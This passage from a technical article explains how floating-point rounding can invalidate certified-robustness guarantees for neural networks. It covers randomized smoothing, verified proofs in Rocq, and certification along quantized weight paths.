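An older verifier, ERAN, also accounts for rounding but loses more certifications by doing so. Murray adapted it to float32 in a way that deliberately undercounted the rounding. Even so, the share of Fashion MNIST images that it certified and the network labeled correctly fell from 49.4% to 17.5%. With the float64 run, the share for Murray's certifier fell from 79.5% to 79.1%. ERAN adds an allowance for rounding error at every multiplication in its analysis, and these allowances compound with depth and width.

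### Noise that reveals where it started

The proof behind randomized smoothing relies on the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlapping, so that the vote at one input constrains the vote at the other. Voráček and Hein (2022) show in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that rounding can destroy this overlap.

Their simplest classifier takes a single number x and tests whether (x − a) + a equals x after rounding, with a = 210/255. Essentially every noisy copy of a passes, because the program made it by adding noise to a. Noisy copies of 0 pass only about 46% of the time. The vote at a is therefore nearly unanimous, and the standard procedure certifies that the label stays the same within a radius of 1.26. But the vote goes the other way at 0, which is only 0.82 from a.

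In an image with thousands of pixel values, the last digits can reveal with near certainty which image the program started from. Voráček and Hein used this to build a classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, reduced to two classes. The classifier received a certified radius of 3 on every image, even though each had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

Their repair rounds every noisy image to a fixed, coarser grid. The program draws the rounded values directly from random integers, with probabilities computed to high precision, and never adds Gaussian noise in floating point. In the example above, the certified radius drops to 0.6, which is correct. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the share of images certified at each radius changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. When all images shared the same noise, certification took 9.87 seconds per image instead of 9.82.

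Smoothing the weights has the same weakness, because the last digits of a noisy weight can reveal the original weight. The same repair applies directly if the weights already lie on an evenly spaced grid, as they do after ordinary quantization.

If a program rounds up when calculating a certified radius, the result can be slightly too large even when the vote count is correct. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes adversarial examples inside certified radii even for linear models, whose certificates are exact in real arithmetic. It proposes rounded interval arithmetic as a defense, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

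### Four layers of trust

A certificate for a deployed network depends on four layers, and an error in any of them can invalidate it.

| Layer | Example of a failure | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Tsai and colleagues' limit on activations, which can fail after the first hidden layer | a proof checked by computer |
| Implementation | the added 10⁻⁹ that made norms too small | verified code |
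| Arithmetic | the bias of 1,000,000 that cancels only in real arithmetic | a rounding bound, or exact arithmetic on both sides |
| Deployed hardware and software | a convolution algorithm that rounds differently | a stated and tested model of the machine |

Murray and Tobler and colleagues verify different parts of the certification. Rocq, a program that verifies every logical step of a proof, has checked Murray's theorems, including those about Gram iteration. The proofs assume ten textbook facts about matrix norms and standard axioms from Rocq's library. But the certifier that produced the results above is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Murray checked that its real-arithmetic part reproduces the verified certifier's outputs on the three image networks, and audited the rest by hand. Tobler and colleagues have verified code, but their theorem applies to a network whose arithmetic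 has no rounding.

Murray used generative AI to develop the proofs and write the Python. This matters little for the proofs, because Rocq rejects an invalid step whoever wrote it, but the Python has no comparable protection. People still need to check that the Rocq definitions, assumptions and theorem statements mean what they should, which is much less work than checking the proofs.

The arithmetic performed when the network runs is the hardest part to specify. Murray's bounds hold for any order of summation, but they assume standard rounding. In float32, TensorFlow departs from this by replacing numbers smaller in magnitude than about 10⁻³⁸ with zero. Murray derives slightly larger error terms that cover this, though Rocq hasn't checked them. The theory doesn't cover fused operations or low-precision accelerators. Murray also cites earlier work on backdoors triggered by the machine, for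 example by the order in which it adds numbers. Jia and Rinard sensibly suggest that verifiers should state which ways of running the network their results cover.

### The real path and the stored weights

The weights on a path through weight space need rounding too. Both endpoints are stored networks, but a point between them usually requires weights that the number format can't hold exactly. The program rounds each weight, so it runs a network slightly off the line. As the path parameter t increases, the stored weights stay constant for an interval and then jump, so the program can run only finitely many weight settings near the continuous path.

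A proof for the real path can cover those settings if it leaves room for rounding. Let Q limit how much the margin can change when the program rounds the weights at any point of the path, and let E limit the rounding error in running the resulting network. In the earlier method that divides the path into cells of width h, the test for each cell becomes

computed margin at the center > L·h/2 + 2E + 2Q

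where L now limits how fast the margin changes with t. As in Murray's certificate, the rounding terms appear twice because the proof crosses to real arithmetic at the center of the cell and back again at another point. If the test succeeds for every cell, the label is fixed on the real path and at every stored setting the program could use for a point on it.

Murray's method can supply E for dense ReLU networks. Along a straight path, each layer's norm is at most the larger of its two endpoint norms, and the same is true of the norm of |W_l|, so one calculation covers the whole path if it includes a small allowance for rounding the weights.

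Q can be large when the available bound is loose. For ten layers of width 100, under the norm bound, the margin could change by up to 5.2×10⁸ times the largest weight change. Storing weights of up to 0.1 in float32 changes them by at most 3.7×10⁻⁹, which gives Q ≈ 1.9. If the margin stays near 10, the 2Q term raises the number of evaluations needed from about 10,000 to about 17,000, before counting E. In 16-bit floating point, Q would be about 16,000, which is far too large for the proof to work. In float64, Q would be less than 10⁻⁸.

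Comparing the two networks directly may give a smaller Q. *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression* (2023) bounds the largest difference between the outputs of a network and its quantized version over a set of inputs.

With interval bounds, Q is often unnecessary. If each box is wide enough to contain both the unrounded and rounded weights, its certificate covers both. The interval calculation must round its limits outward, and E must still cover rounding errors that occur when the network runs.

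Stored weights are exact fractions, so the exact method for ReLU networks can compute its polynomials and count their roots without rounding. This settles the label everywhere on the path when the network is evaluated in exact arithmetic. A machine that rounds may still compute a different label where the margin is smaller than its rounding error.

Algebraic proofs can fail in the same way. If a program adds a constant and later subtracts it, and that constant grows from 0 to 100,000,000 along a path, the exact score is 1 at every point, but the float32 score at the end is 0. Rescaling a neuron by a power of two is safer, because floating point multiplies and divides by powers of two exactly unless the numbers become too large or too small for the format.

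One can also skip the real-valued path and test every setting the machine can reach. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) does this for inputs by rounding them to a grid coarse enough that the deployed program can be run on every possible value. The same approach works for weight paths.

Suppose both endpoints have 8-bit weights on the same grid, and the program rounds the interpolated weights to that grid. Each weight takes at most 256 values along the path, so it changes at most 255 times. A network with 100,000 weights then passes through at most about 25.5 million combinations of weights. Testing one input on all of them takes about 2.6 trillion multiplications, which one computer can do. This test needs no Lipschitz bound or rounding term and finds every label change on the stored path, but its result holds only for the program and hardware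 that ran it.
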